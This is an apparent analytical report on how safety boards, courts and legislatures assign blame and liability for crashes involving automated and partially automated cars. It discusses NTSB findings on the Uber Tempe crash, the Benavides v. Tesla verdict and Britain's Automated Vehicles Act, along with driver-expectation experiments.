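The board's findings only partly fit a rule that assigns the probable cause to whoever had the last chance to prevent the crash. Green traces this idea to Jerome Lederer, an early head of American air safety investigation, who treated the proximate cause as the probable cause and more remote causes as contributing factors. The rule would explain why the board put Uber's operator above Uber's managers in the Tempe crash. But the software had the last useful chance to act there, since it identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly before the operator looked up. In Williston, the board named the truck driver first, although the Tesla driver had a later chance to act. In Mountain View, the rule would have left only the driver in the probable cause, because he could have corrected the steering.

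A second possibility is that the board looks for failures to carry out an assigned duty. This fits most of the people in the table. The truck drivers in Florida had to give way, and Uber paid its operator to watch the road. Police cited the Las Vegas truck driver because the alley was one-way and for exit only. But the pedestrian in Tempe also broke Arizona's traffic law and the Philadelphia driver broke the speed limit, yet the table lists both only as contributing factors. Duty also doesn't explain the entry for Autopilot in Mountain View, where the board attributed the steering to the system's limitations, not a malfunction.

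The evidence suggests that the board does not rank causes by how easily someone could change them, although doing so would suit an agency whose purpose is prevention. In Tempe, the board put the operator's inattention first but addressed none of its six recommendations to operators. It sent one to Uber, two to Arizona, two to NHTSA and one to the association of state administrators.

Investigators may also treat a harmful action by the automation as more of a cause than a harmful omission, as people often do. In Mountain View, Autopilot steered a car into a barrier, and the board listed this first in the probable cause. In San Antonio, Ford's system failed to brake, and the board listed this second. But in Culver City, where Autopilot accelerated towards the fire truck, the probable cause included the design's tolerance of inattention and left out the acceleration.

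The duty rule fits best, though only loosely. The board usually starts with a road user who clearly did something wrong, then turns to whoever made the mistake more likely or failed to guard against it. There are too many exceptions to read the ranks as a measure of how much each factor mattered.

### Applying a but-for test to Tempe

A but-for test is a standard way to decide whether a factor was a cause at all, by considering whether the crash would still have happened without it. The table applies the test to the Tempe crash, using evidence from the NTSB and the braking calculations given earlier. The judgements about likely effects are this report's own.

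| Change | Likely effect | Place in the NTSB's report |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits for the SUV to pass | No crash | Contributing factor |
| Operator watches the road | Probably no crash | Probable cause |
| Software predicts that the pedestrian will cross | Probably no crash | Finding |
| Volvo's own emergency braking stays on | No crash, or a milder one | Finding |
| Second operator stays in the vehicle | Possibly no crash | Finding |
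| Uber reviews the cabin video and acts on it | Possibly no crash | Contributing factor |
| Software brakes at once, within its existing limits | Crash at about 35 mph instead of 39 | Finding |
| Arizona requires and checks a safety plan | Unknown | Contributing factor |

At least three of these factors were probably necessary for the crash, so the test of necessity gives no reason to rank one above the others. The test also includes factors that nobody would list in a report, such as the SUV's departure time. Herzberg would have crossed safely if the SUV had started its lap ten seconds later, but knowing this doesn't help investigators prevent another crash.

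Whether an attentive operator would have prevented the crash or made it less severe is less certain than the board's ranking suggests. The board estimated that such an operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The 4-second estimate counts from roughly when the sensors first detected her. The SUV was still in a curve then, and the board accepted that drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their lane. It therefore wrote only that an attentive operator would "likely" have had enough time.

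Probabilities do not provide a way to rank the causes either. Suppose a fatal crash requires four independent failures: a pedestrian steps out, the software misjudges her path, the backup brake is off and the operator is looking away. The chance of a crash is then the product of the four probabilities, so halving any of them halves the risk. In practice, the failures are not independent. Operators tend to pay less attention as software improves, so halving the chance of a software error may reduce the risk by less than half.

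Any ranking needs a further standard, such as who had a duty, who could act most easily, or who controlled the most factors. Uber ranks first by number of factors controlled, because it directly controlled the software and the backup brake, and it could influence the operator's attention by keeping a second person in the car or by watching the video.

### Green's objection to naming the operator first

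Green agrees with almost all of the board's analysis of Tempe but finds its conclusion "nothing short of astonishing". The board explained at length that people are poor at watching a reliable system, and that Uber had put its operator in that position. The board then named her inattention as the probable cause. Green thinks it should have traced the cause back to the conditions that produced the inattention, above all 72 uneventful trips round the same route.

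Green prefers to ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had months to design its testing and knew about the problem. He argues that the pedestrian was also better placed than the operator to avoid the crash, because headlights are easy to see at night, cars could come from only one direction, and she could wait as long as she liked. He thinks her behaviour was probably the major cause, but insists that causing a death is different from being to blame for it.

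In Green's view, several well-known biases lead investigators to blame the person nearest the crash. People tend to see an event as the cause of whatever follows it closely in time and space. They also explain others' behaviour by character more than by circumstances. The cabin video reinforced both habits because it showed a few seconds of a woman looking down and none of Uber's decisions. Green cites a review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in 26 of which the board gave a human cause. This suggests bias but does not show that the board was wrong in those cases. His account of a 1978 collision between two aircraft over San Diego is better evidence that the ranking of causes can change without a change in the facts. The board first named the pilots' behaviour as the probable cause, but ten years later it issued a new report that agreed with a dissenter who had blamed the air traffic control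 system.

Other parts of Green's case are weaker. He concludes that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome", because few people supervising a reliable automated vehicle would have avoided Herzberg even if they had been watching the road. The board's estimate of 2 to 4 seconds makes this very doubtful. He also argues that the operator could expect the system to ask her to take over in good time, as a Level 3 car should. But Uber had trained its operators to watch the road constantly and to intervene without being asked.

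Green calls the board's use of "complacency" circular because it infers complacency from the crash. This criticism is unfair, since the camera had recorded the operator's long glances away well before anything went wrong. His argument also excuses lapses of attention better than it excuses watching television, because nobody can stay fully alert for 73 laps, but people can decide whether to start a video before setting off. Uber's managers could have foreseen both problems, which strengthens the case against Uber but does not remove the operator's part in the crash.

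### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. She compares the nearest human operator, who absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

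Whether the operator in the Tempe crash was a moral crumple zone depends on when the analysis begins. She fits the idea closely in the last 1.2 seconds before impact, because Uber's software relied on her to handle the emergency but did not alert her until it was too late to do anything useful. She fits it less well in the preceding seconds, because she had a working steering wheel and brake pedal and an unobstructed view.

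The Las Vegas attendant is a clearer example, although little was at stake. His employer expected him to supervise the shuttle, but the only device he could have steered it with was out of reach, and investigators named his absence from the controls as the contributing factor. In San Antonio, the Ford driver had full control of his car but lacked important information, because Ford's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule. Elish's concept concerns limited control, but arguably it should cover limited knowledge too.

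### Methods that map the whole system

Accident researchers have developed methods that do not require a first cause. In 2019, Neville Stanton and colleagues compared several of them on the Tempe crash. AcciMap and STAMP are two well-known examples. The brief applications here are the author's own and rely on the facts in the NTSB report.

An AcciMap, a diagram based on the work of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, places government at the top, followed by regulators, company management and staff, with physical events at the bottom. Arrows show how decisions at one level shaped conditions at another. For Tempe, the top level would include an order that Arizona's governor signed on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. The order required companies to state in writing that they met certain requirements, but only if they tested vehicles with nobody inside. The state had no process for checking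 these statements. Arrows would lead down to Uber and then to its use of a single, barely supervised operator.

The diagram shows a link that is easy to miss in the board's two ranks: Arizona and Uber both counted on the human operator as a safeguard, without checking that she was working as one. Arizona required less of Uber because there was a human in the vehicle, and Uber's engineers relied on the same person when they limited emergency braking.

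STAMP, developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. For each person or organisation with some control, the analyst asks what they could do and what information they received. In the Uber crash, three parties had the power to intervene but did not get the information they needed in time. Uber's supervisors could retrain or dismiss an inattentive operator, but they seldom looked at the footage that would have identified one. The operator could brake, but she was not looking, and the software did not alert her when it had difficulty classifying the object. Arizona could suspend testing, as it did eight days after the crash, but it had not required the information it needed to act sooner.

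The methods lead to slightly different remedies. The AcciMap draws attention to high-level decisions, such as Arizona's exemption, while STAMP draws attention to missing feedback, such as an alert when the software keeps changing an object's label. Both share some of the weakness of the but-for test, because an analyst can always add another box to the AcciMap or another control loop to the STAMP analysis, and has to decide when to stop.

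### How far the board's replies go

The NTSB formally answers its critics by saying that it does not assign fault or blame, and it prints a statement to that effect in its reports. This describes the board's legal role well but is less convincing as a response to the criticism. "Failure of the vehicle operator to monitor" implies fault, and readers take the order of causes seriously. Good Morning America described the truck driver's failure to yield in Williston as part of the "primary probable cause" and Tesla's design as a contributing factor. If the board does not intend to rank responsibility, it could explain in each report what "probable cause" and "contributing factor" mean.

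The NTSB's recommendations are a better defence. The recipients in the table are all companies, public agencies or industry bodies, not drivers. After Tempe, the NTSB asked Arizona to make developers submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate it before granting a permit. It asked NHTSA to require safety assessments from developers and to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. These measures address the conditions that Green thinks the board neglected.

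But recommendations can take years to have any effect, while the statement of cause is public at once. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving unit and the board closed its recommendation to the unit in April 2024. It gives no closing date for the recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona. It adds that developers still submit safety assessments to NHTSA voluntarily, that NHTSA does not evaluate them, and that many contain little meaningful information.

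The board can also reply that these drivers neglected a duty they knew about. Uber's operator had learned the rule against phones in training, the Culver City driver knew that Autopilot did not fully drive the car, and the San Antonio driver understood BlueCruise well. This is a good reason to include them in the probable cause, but it does not settle whether they should rank above the companies, which knew that people supervise automation badly and relied on human supervision anyway. Before the crash, Uber had caught operators using phones, so it too had failed to act on something it knew.

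The Dutch Safety Board took another approach in its 2019 study *Who Is in Control?*, which examined the risks of driver-assistance systems in general. A study this broad can concentrate on how such systems reach the road and what drivers understand about them, without ranking each party's mistakes in a single collision. But it puts less pressure on any particular company, and it may not uncover details as specific as Uber's discarded tracking history or Ford's 65 mph rule.

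The NTSB could investigate crashes in the same detail without ranking their causes. It did so in Culver City, where it included the driver's inattention, Autopilot's design and the driver's misuse of the system in the probable cause and listed no contributing factors. A similar statement for Tempe would have named the operator, Uber, the pedestrian and Arizona without ranking them. The board could still have made the same recommendations, because they rest on its findings rather than on the order of the causes.

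## How courts and legislatures divide liability

A safety board can list several causes of a crash without deciding what anyone owes, but a court must reach a verdict on particular defendants. In the cases described here, prosecutors charged drivers and operators over deaths but charged no vehicle company over a death. Civil plaintiffs have had more success against the companies, which can also afford to pay damages.

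### Who faced criminal charges

| Crash | Defendant | Charge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Uber | None | Prosecutor declined to charge, March 2019 |
| Tempe, 2018 | Test operator | Negligent homicide | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' supervised probation |
| Gardena, 2019 | Tesla driver | Vehicular manslaughter, two counts | No-contest plea, two years' probation |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Cruise | Giving a false record to federal investigators | Deferred prosecution, $500,000 fine |
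| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford driver | Homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, and others | Pending in March 2026 |
| Katy, 2026 | Tesla driver | Manslaughter | Charged |

Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County attorney, decided whether to charge Uber, because the local prosecutor's office had worked with the company on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 she wrote, with little explanation, that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and she advised the police to get more expert analysis of what the operator should have seen. Her decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety culture. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

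A grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in August 2020. In Arizona, that charge requires proof that the defendant grossly failed to perceive a serious risk and that this failure caused the death. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty instead to endangerment, which is recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Endangerment requires a more culpable state of mind than negligent homicide, but not proof that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore did not settle how much of Herzberg's death was due to Vasquez and how much to Uber.

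In the Gardena case, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway near Los Angeles on 29 December 2019, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was not working as a professional operator. His prosecution was probably the first American felony case against someone using a widely sold partial automation system. The charging documents did not mention Autopilot.

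On 28 August 2024, prosecutors in Philadelphia filed charges against the driver that included homicide and tampering with evidence, according to 6abc's *Woman charged with fatal DUI crash on I-95 in Philadelphia* (2024). ABC News' *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged* quotes the state police as saying that no such technology "should ever be left alone to perform the driving tasks".

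The driver's lawyer noted that Pennsylvania law requires "that the DUI caused the homicide", according to IMPO's *Philadelphia Woman Driving Partially Automated Mustang Mach-E Charged After Deadly Crash*. The defence can therefore argue about BlueCruise's role, because an alert driver at her speed would have had only just enough distance to stop. But prosecutors do not usually have to prove that alcohol was the only cause, and she chose the speed. Newsday reported at the end of March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

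### Why Cruise paid for its reports

A driver's offence is easier to prove than a company's. Traffic law requires the person at the wheel to watch the road, and a cabin camera or a phone log can show that they did not. At Uber, different people decided to remove the second operator, leave the video mostly unwatched and suppress the brakes. To convict the company of homicide, a prosecutor would have had to show gross negligence in decisions that may each have looked tolerable to the person who made them. American prosecutors seldom try, and the best-known attempt, against Ford over three deaths in a Pinto, ended in an acquittal in Indiana in 1980.

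The pedestrian in the Cruise crash survived, and a human driver had hit her first, so homicide was never an issue. But Cruise had sent the federal government a written report that left out that its car had dragged her. A false report is much easier to prosecute than a bad design, because it is a dated document that investigators can compare with the company's own video and chat messages. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay $500,000, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met their conditions for three years. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports, and California's utilities commission had imposed a $112,500 penalty for withholding information.

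These penalties total about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12 million to settle her claim, probably several times the total public penalties, and losing its California permits cost the company far more than either.

### The crash in *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most important civil case concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S home on Autopilot, on a two-lane road that had a 45 mph limit and ended at a T-junction. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

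The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) is the fullest public account of the evidence before trial. The junction was visible from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at the car's speed, and the driver, McGee, admitted that nothing had prevented him from stopping.

McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that kind of road. The car displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he did so, but the message appeared 66 seconds before the crash. The car continued to steer itself. Both sides agreed that Autopilot stayed at least partly engaged, because he had pressed the pedal no more than 20% of the way down. They disagreed on whether pressing the pedal had also switched off the automatic emergency braking.

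The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no collision warning and did not brake. Autopilot showed a visual alert and switched off 1.65 seconds, or about 46 metres, before impact. Stopping from 62 mph at 7 m/s² takes about 55 metres even with no reaction time, so by then McGee could only have reduced the impact.

### What the jury heard about Tesla

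The judge, Beth Bloom, dismissed the claims that Tesla had built the car defectively or negligently misrepresented it. She let the jury decide whether the design was defective and whether the warnings were inadequate. The plaintiffs said the car lacked a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane.

The plaintiffs' weakest argument against Tesla was about braking. Their own expert, Alan Moore, conceded that he had never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for objects outside the lane would cause more false alarms, which is a real drawback.

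The evidence on driver monitoring was much stronger. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for ignoring its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems had recorded all of this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use.

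The plaintiffs' human-factors expert, Mary Cummings, testified that the 2023 recall's longer suspension would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot that day and so prevented the crash. She admitted she could not know whether he would have reached for his phone anyway, and drivers without Autopilot had also run that stop sign. Still, a longer suspension would have needed no new technology, since Tesla already had a short one that drivers could easily reset.

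McGee's testimony helped both sides. He knew that stop signs were his responsibility and that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving. He also thought that if there was a parked car, his car "would stop and not hit it". A driver can accept legal responsibility for a crash while still expecting the car to prevent one. According to Stempel (2025), Bloom cited McGee's expectation as a reason why his careless driving did not automatically make him the sole cause of the crash.

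The marketing evidence was vivid but less closely tied to the crash. Two days before the crash, Elon Musk had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. An earlier Tesla video had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's prediction, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase, though he had probably watched other Tesla videos online. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Even that small share is a lot of drivers when a company sells millions of cars.

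The jury also heard about a record of what the car had detected, which Tesla had failed to produce and a forensic specialist working for the plaintiffs had recovered. Tesla said the failure was a mistake and not deliberate, Fortune (2025) reported. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025, after the trial, the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

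### How percentages became dollars

On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs, but Florida lets a jury assign fault to someone outside the case. The jury put the harm at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo and $59 million for Benavides Leon's family.

Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owes 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's share of $86.43 million from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

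The same percentages would lead to very different payments in other states, or if the driver had been the one hurt. The table assumes a loss of $10 million and a jury that finds the driver 67% at fault.

| Person hurt | Rule | Manufacturer owes |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Each party pays its own share | $3.3 million |
| Bystander | Any party at fault can owe the whole sum | Up to $10 million |
| Driver | Own fault reduces the award | $3.3 million |
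| Driver | No award if mostly at fault | Nothing |

Most American states use some form of the rule in the last row. Florida adopted it in 2023, too late to affect crashes in 2019. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves, and that a driver with McGee's share of the fault would usually collect nothing. The verdict may therefore do little for families like those of the Williston and Delray Beach drivers, even if other juries agree with this jury about the design.

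### Tesla's arguments and the appeal

Tesla (2025) asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that McGee alone caused the crash, that Tesla had warned him repeatedly, and that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It wrote that "[n]o other car in existence would have stopped" when its driver was telling it to go.

That may well be true of braking, but it does not answer the other two complaints. Cadillac was already selling a car with a driver-facing camera and hands-free steering restricted to mapped highways, and Tesla's software already identified the type of road. Tesla says in its motion that the plaintiffs' experts found no comparable 2019 car with "all of those features", which is a narrower claim than saying no car had any of them.

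The Chamber of Commerce argues that Tesla had no duty to warn of obvious dangers, such as speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. People know this is dangerous, but they may not expect a car advertised as having advanced safety systems to detect a parked vehicle and drive into it without warning the driver. Stempel reported that Bloom also thought a jury could conclude that Autopilot's risks were hard to find in a manual on a touchscreen.

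Tesla has a better chance of reducing the punitive award. Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025 a Florida appeal court ruled in *Tesla v. Banner*, a suit over the Delray Beach crash, that the family could not seek punitive damages, because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had warned against misuse. The court reversed a trial judge who had found "reasonable evidence" that Musk and other managers knew of a defect (Insurance Journal, *Judge Finds Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew About Autopilot Defect*, 2023). Federal courts normally follow state appeal courts on state law. The plaintiffs can probably best distinguish their case by pointing to McGee's 23 strikeouts, which gave Tesla a record of one driver's repeated misuse.

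The missing data could also help Tesla. In a podcast interview, Cummings said she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up data. Tesla attached the transcript to its motion, presumably because, according to the company, Bloom had ruled the data evidence irrelevant to punitive damages. Cummings was guessing at the jury's reasons, and she was a paid witness for the plaintiffs.

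Florida also generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the limit to the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. The Chamber of Commerce applies it to Tesla's share, which would allow $127.71 million. The Chamber cites *Coates*, in which the Florida Supreme Court compared the punitive award with the compensatory damages left after a reduction for fault. *Coates* is a strong precedent, but the cases differ because the reduction there was for a smoker's own share of the blame, and nobody blamed Benavides Leon or Angulo.

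| Possible result | Compensatory, $ million | Punitive, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Punitive capped at three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Punitive equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| Both reduced as Tesla proposes | 23.0 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Verdict reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

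Before the trial, Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune. Ignoring legal costs and interest, Tesla will have saved money by refusing only if the appeal ends in one of the outcomes in the last three rows.

Bloom upheld the whole judgment in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The attorneys general of those three states and a conservative legal group filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company cannot deserve punishment when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. This does not quite follow,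 since a company that played a minor part in causing a crash can still have been grossly negligent. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

### Cases that ended without a verdict

Few such suits reach a jury. Tesla won two California trials over Autopilot in 2023 and has settled many other claims. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the suit over Walter Huang's death at Mountain View was settled for an undisclosed sum on the eve of trial, in April 2024. No jury therefore weighed his phone game and his knowledge of the fault against Autopilot's steering.

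Tesla continued to settle lawsuits after the Benavides verdict. In June 2026 it settled a suit over a 2023 Arizona crash in which a car using Full Self-Driving killed a pedestrian (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). In September it settled another over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a trial about Musk's marketing claims (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*). Settlements pay families sooner, but they produce no public finding and often keep the evidence private.

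The family of Martha Avila, who died in her house in Katy, has sued both Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026). Their case against Tesla looks harder to win than *Benavides*, because this driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. In Texas, a defendant normally owes the full damages only if its share of the fault exceeds 50%, so with a 33% share Tesla would again pay only a third.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

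The Key Largo case took more than six years to reach a verdict. Legislatures can instead decide before any crash who is responsible for a car that drives itself. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is one of the most complete attempts to do this.

Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. It must drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives. Regulators can fine that company, order it to fix a problem or withdraw the authorisation. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the trip.

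A person in the driving seat becomes a "user in charge" and, while the system is driving, is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They remain responsible for insurance, the car's condition and children's seat belts. The immunity ends if the car prompts them to take over and they fail to do so within the time allowed. Arguments about blame will therefore probably shift to whether the prompt was clear and left enough time.

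The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. Senior managers can be personally liable, and the penalties are heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured. These offences would cover conduct like Cruise's more directly than the American law on false records. The Act also restricts marketing that could lead people to think a car drives itself when it does not. California's motor vehicle department achieved a similar result by threatening Tesla's sales licence over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" until the company changed its marketing in early 2026.

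Under the Act, government inspectors will investigate incidents to find ways of reducing risk, not to establish blame or liability. The NTSB has a similar role, but the British inspectors will work in a system that has already named a responsible company, so they should have less need to decide between a driver and a manufacturer.

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, victims will not have to prove a design defect. The insurer pays when a car that was driving itself causes a crash, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The years of argument over code and warnings would be between the insurer and the manufacturer, after the victim had been compensated.

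The 2024 Act became law in May 2024, but much of it is not yet in force because its main provisions depend on further regulations, which the government aims to complete in the second half of 2027. Ministers gave priority to permits for driverless taxis and buses, with pilots planned from spring 2026. Private drivers cannot yet rely on the immunity, and it would not have protected McGee or the BlueCruise drivers anyway, because their cars were only Level 2.

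### American rules for driverless cars

American states regulate driving and the federal government regulates vehicles, a division that works badly when the vehicle drives itself. For years, California police who saw a driverless taxi break a traffic law had nobody to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, state law has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine. Its value depends on whether the department uses accumulated notices to restrict a fleet, much as Koopman's proposed points system would.

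Texas took a more direct approach in 2017 by treating the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for traffic offences. This gives police someone to cite when a driverless taxi illegally passes a stopped school bus. But neither state's rule determines who pays damages after a crash, which still depends mostly on ordinary negligence and product-liability law.

Florida's Senate Bill 1616 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that the bill died in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can file it again. If it had applied in 2019, the punitive damages that made up the largest part of the Benavides award would have been much harder to win.

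Congress has concentrated on safety standards. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill, would require developers to prepare a documented argument that their systems are safe, and would limit the states' power to set their own performance rules. It would leave decisions about fault to state courts rather than create a scheme like Britain's. Under existing federal law, meeting a federal safety standard does not by itself exempt a manufacturer from liability.

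### Should the manufacturer pay?

The case for holding the company liable is strong when a car drives itself with nobody watching, because the passenger cannot prevent a crash and the company controls the software, the choice of roads and the data. Liability is harder to assign at Level 2, because the driver can prevent most crashes and might take even less care if they expect the manufacturer to pay. That effect is probably small, since careless drivers already risk injury and prison.

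The Chamber of Commerce mainly objects that liability works as an "innovation tax". It argues that Tesla might have avoided the suit by leaving out driver assistance, and that drivers would then have lost features that save lives. It compares these features to seat belts, which people can also misuse. The comparison suits automatic emergency braking better than Autopilot, because there is only weak evidence that Level 2 automation prevents crashes. Deaths might not increase if a company dropped automated steering but kept emergency braking.

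The Chamber also warns of hindsight bias. Engineers choose between several risks, but years later a jury sees one crash and one feature that might have prevented it, and that feature may by then be common. Florida tells juries to judge a design by the knowledge available when the company made the car, but people find this hard. The risk of hindsight bias is a good reason to be wary of the claim about braking for objects outside the lane. It is a weaker objection to the claims about driver monitoring and unsuitable roads, because the NTSB had recommended both changes to Tesla in 2017, well before McGee's car was built.

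The Chamber would prefer engineers and regulators to oversee such choices. Regulators can weigh all crashes together, including the ones a feature prevents, and they can set the same rule for every manufacturer. But NHTSA still has no standard for driver monitoring, and without lawsuits Tesla would have faced little pressure to act on the NTSB's recommendations.

Shared fault can also leave a company with too little reason to fix a problem. Suppose a longer lockout would prevent $10 million of harm and cost the maker $5 million in lost sales. The benefit exceeds the cost, but a maker that expects to pay for 33% of the harm would save only $3.3 million by adding the lockout. Drivers cannot add it themselves because they cannot change the software.

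Punitive damages can correct this, though crudely. In *Benavides*, Tesla owes in total about 1.9 times the harm the jury found. That would be too much if every comparable crash led to a judgment. If only about half did, and the rest cost Tesla nothing, it would pay for roughly all the harm, including the drivers' share. Nobody outside the company can work out the proportion, because the terms of most settlements are secret.

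## Experiments on drivers' expectations and on public blame

Investigators can rarely establish what a driver expected the car to do, and juries do not explain the percentages of fault they assign. Researchers can study both expectations and blame more directly by putting many people in the same situation and changing one feature at a time. These experiments are somewhat less realistic, because hardly anyone in them faces a real crash or returns a real verdict.

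### Drivers who watched an obstacle and hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from Volvo Cars, used a test track to stage an event much like the Culver City fire-truck crash. Across three experiments, 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

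Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes either. Victor and colleagues concluded that attention includes understanding that the car will not act and that the driver must, and that cameras cannot measure this understanding. Ford's gaze-tracking camera would probably have rated all 21 drivers attentive.

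Pipkorn, Victor and Dozza (2021) examined the 76 drivers' reactions more closely in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change their responses, and only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed.

With 76 drivers, the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. It estimates how often drivers fail once the car has failed, not how often they crash on real roads, because the researchers made sure that every driver met an obstacle. People on a test track may react late because they trust the researchers not to endanger them, or early because they know someone is watching, so the setting could bias the result in either direction. Half an hour of smooth driving is also much less than the months many owners have had.

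A simulator study from 2026, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, fits the same explanation. In all three events where a hazard developed, drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and so had less time left before a collision. But automation made little difference to when they first looked at the hazard. The one significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who never stepped out, and according to the study it may be due to chance. A simulator cannot reproduce the fear of being hurt, which might make people act sooner.

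### What owners are comfortable with

*Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports a phone and online survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), where two of the three researchers work, had already released the main figures in *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022).

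| System | Users surveyed | Comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors Super Cruise | 200 | 53% |
| Tesla Autopilot | 202 | 42% |
| Nissan/Infiniti ProPILOT Assist | 202 | 12% |

The gap between ProPILOT and the other two is far too large to be due to chance. The gap between Super Cruise and Autopilot is less certain, and with samples of this size it could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 percentage points.

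Super Cruise has the highest figure even though General Motors restricts it to mapped highways and monitors the driver with a camera, much as the NTSB recommended. Hands-free driving may lead people to think the car is in charge, or owners may feel safe because they know a camera will alert them. People who want a self-driving car may also be more likely to choose Super Cruise or Autopilot. A survey of existing owners cannot separate these explanations.

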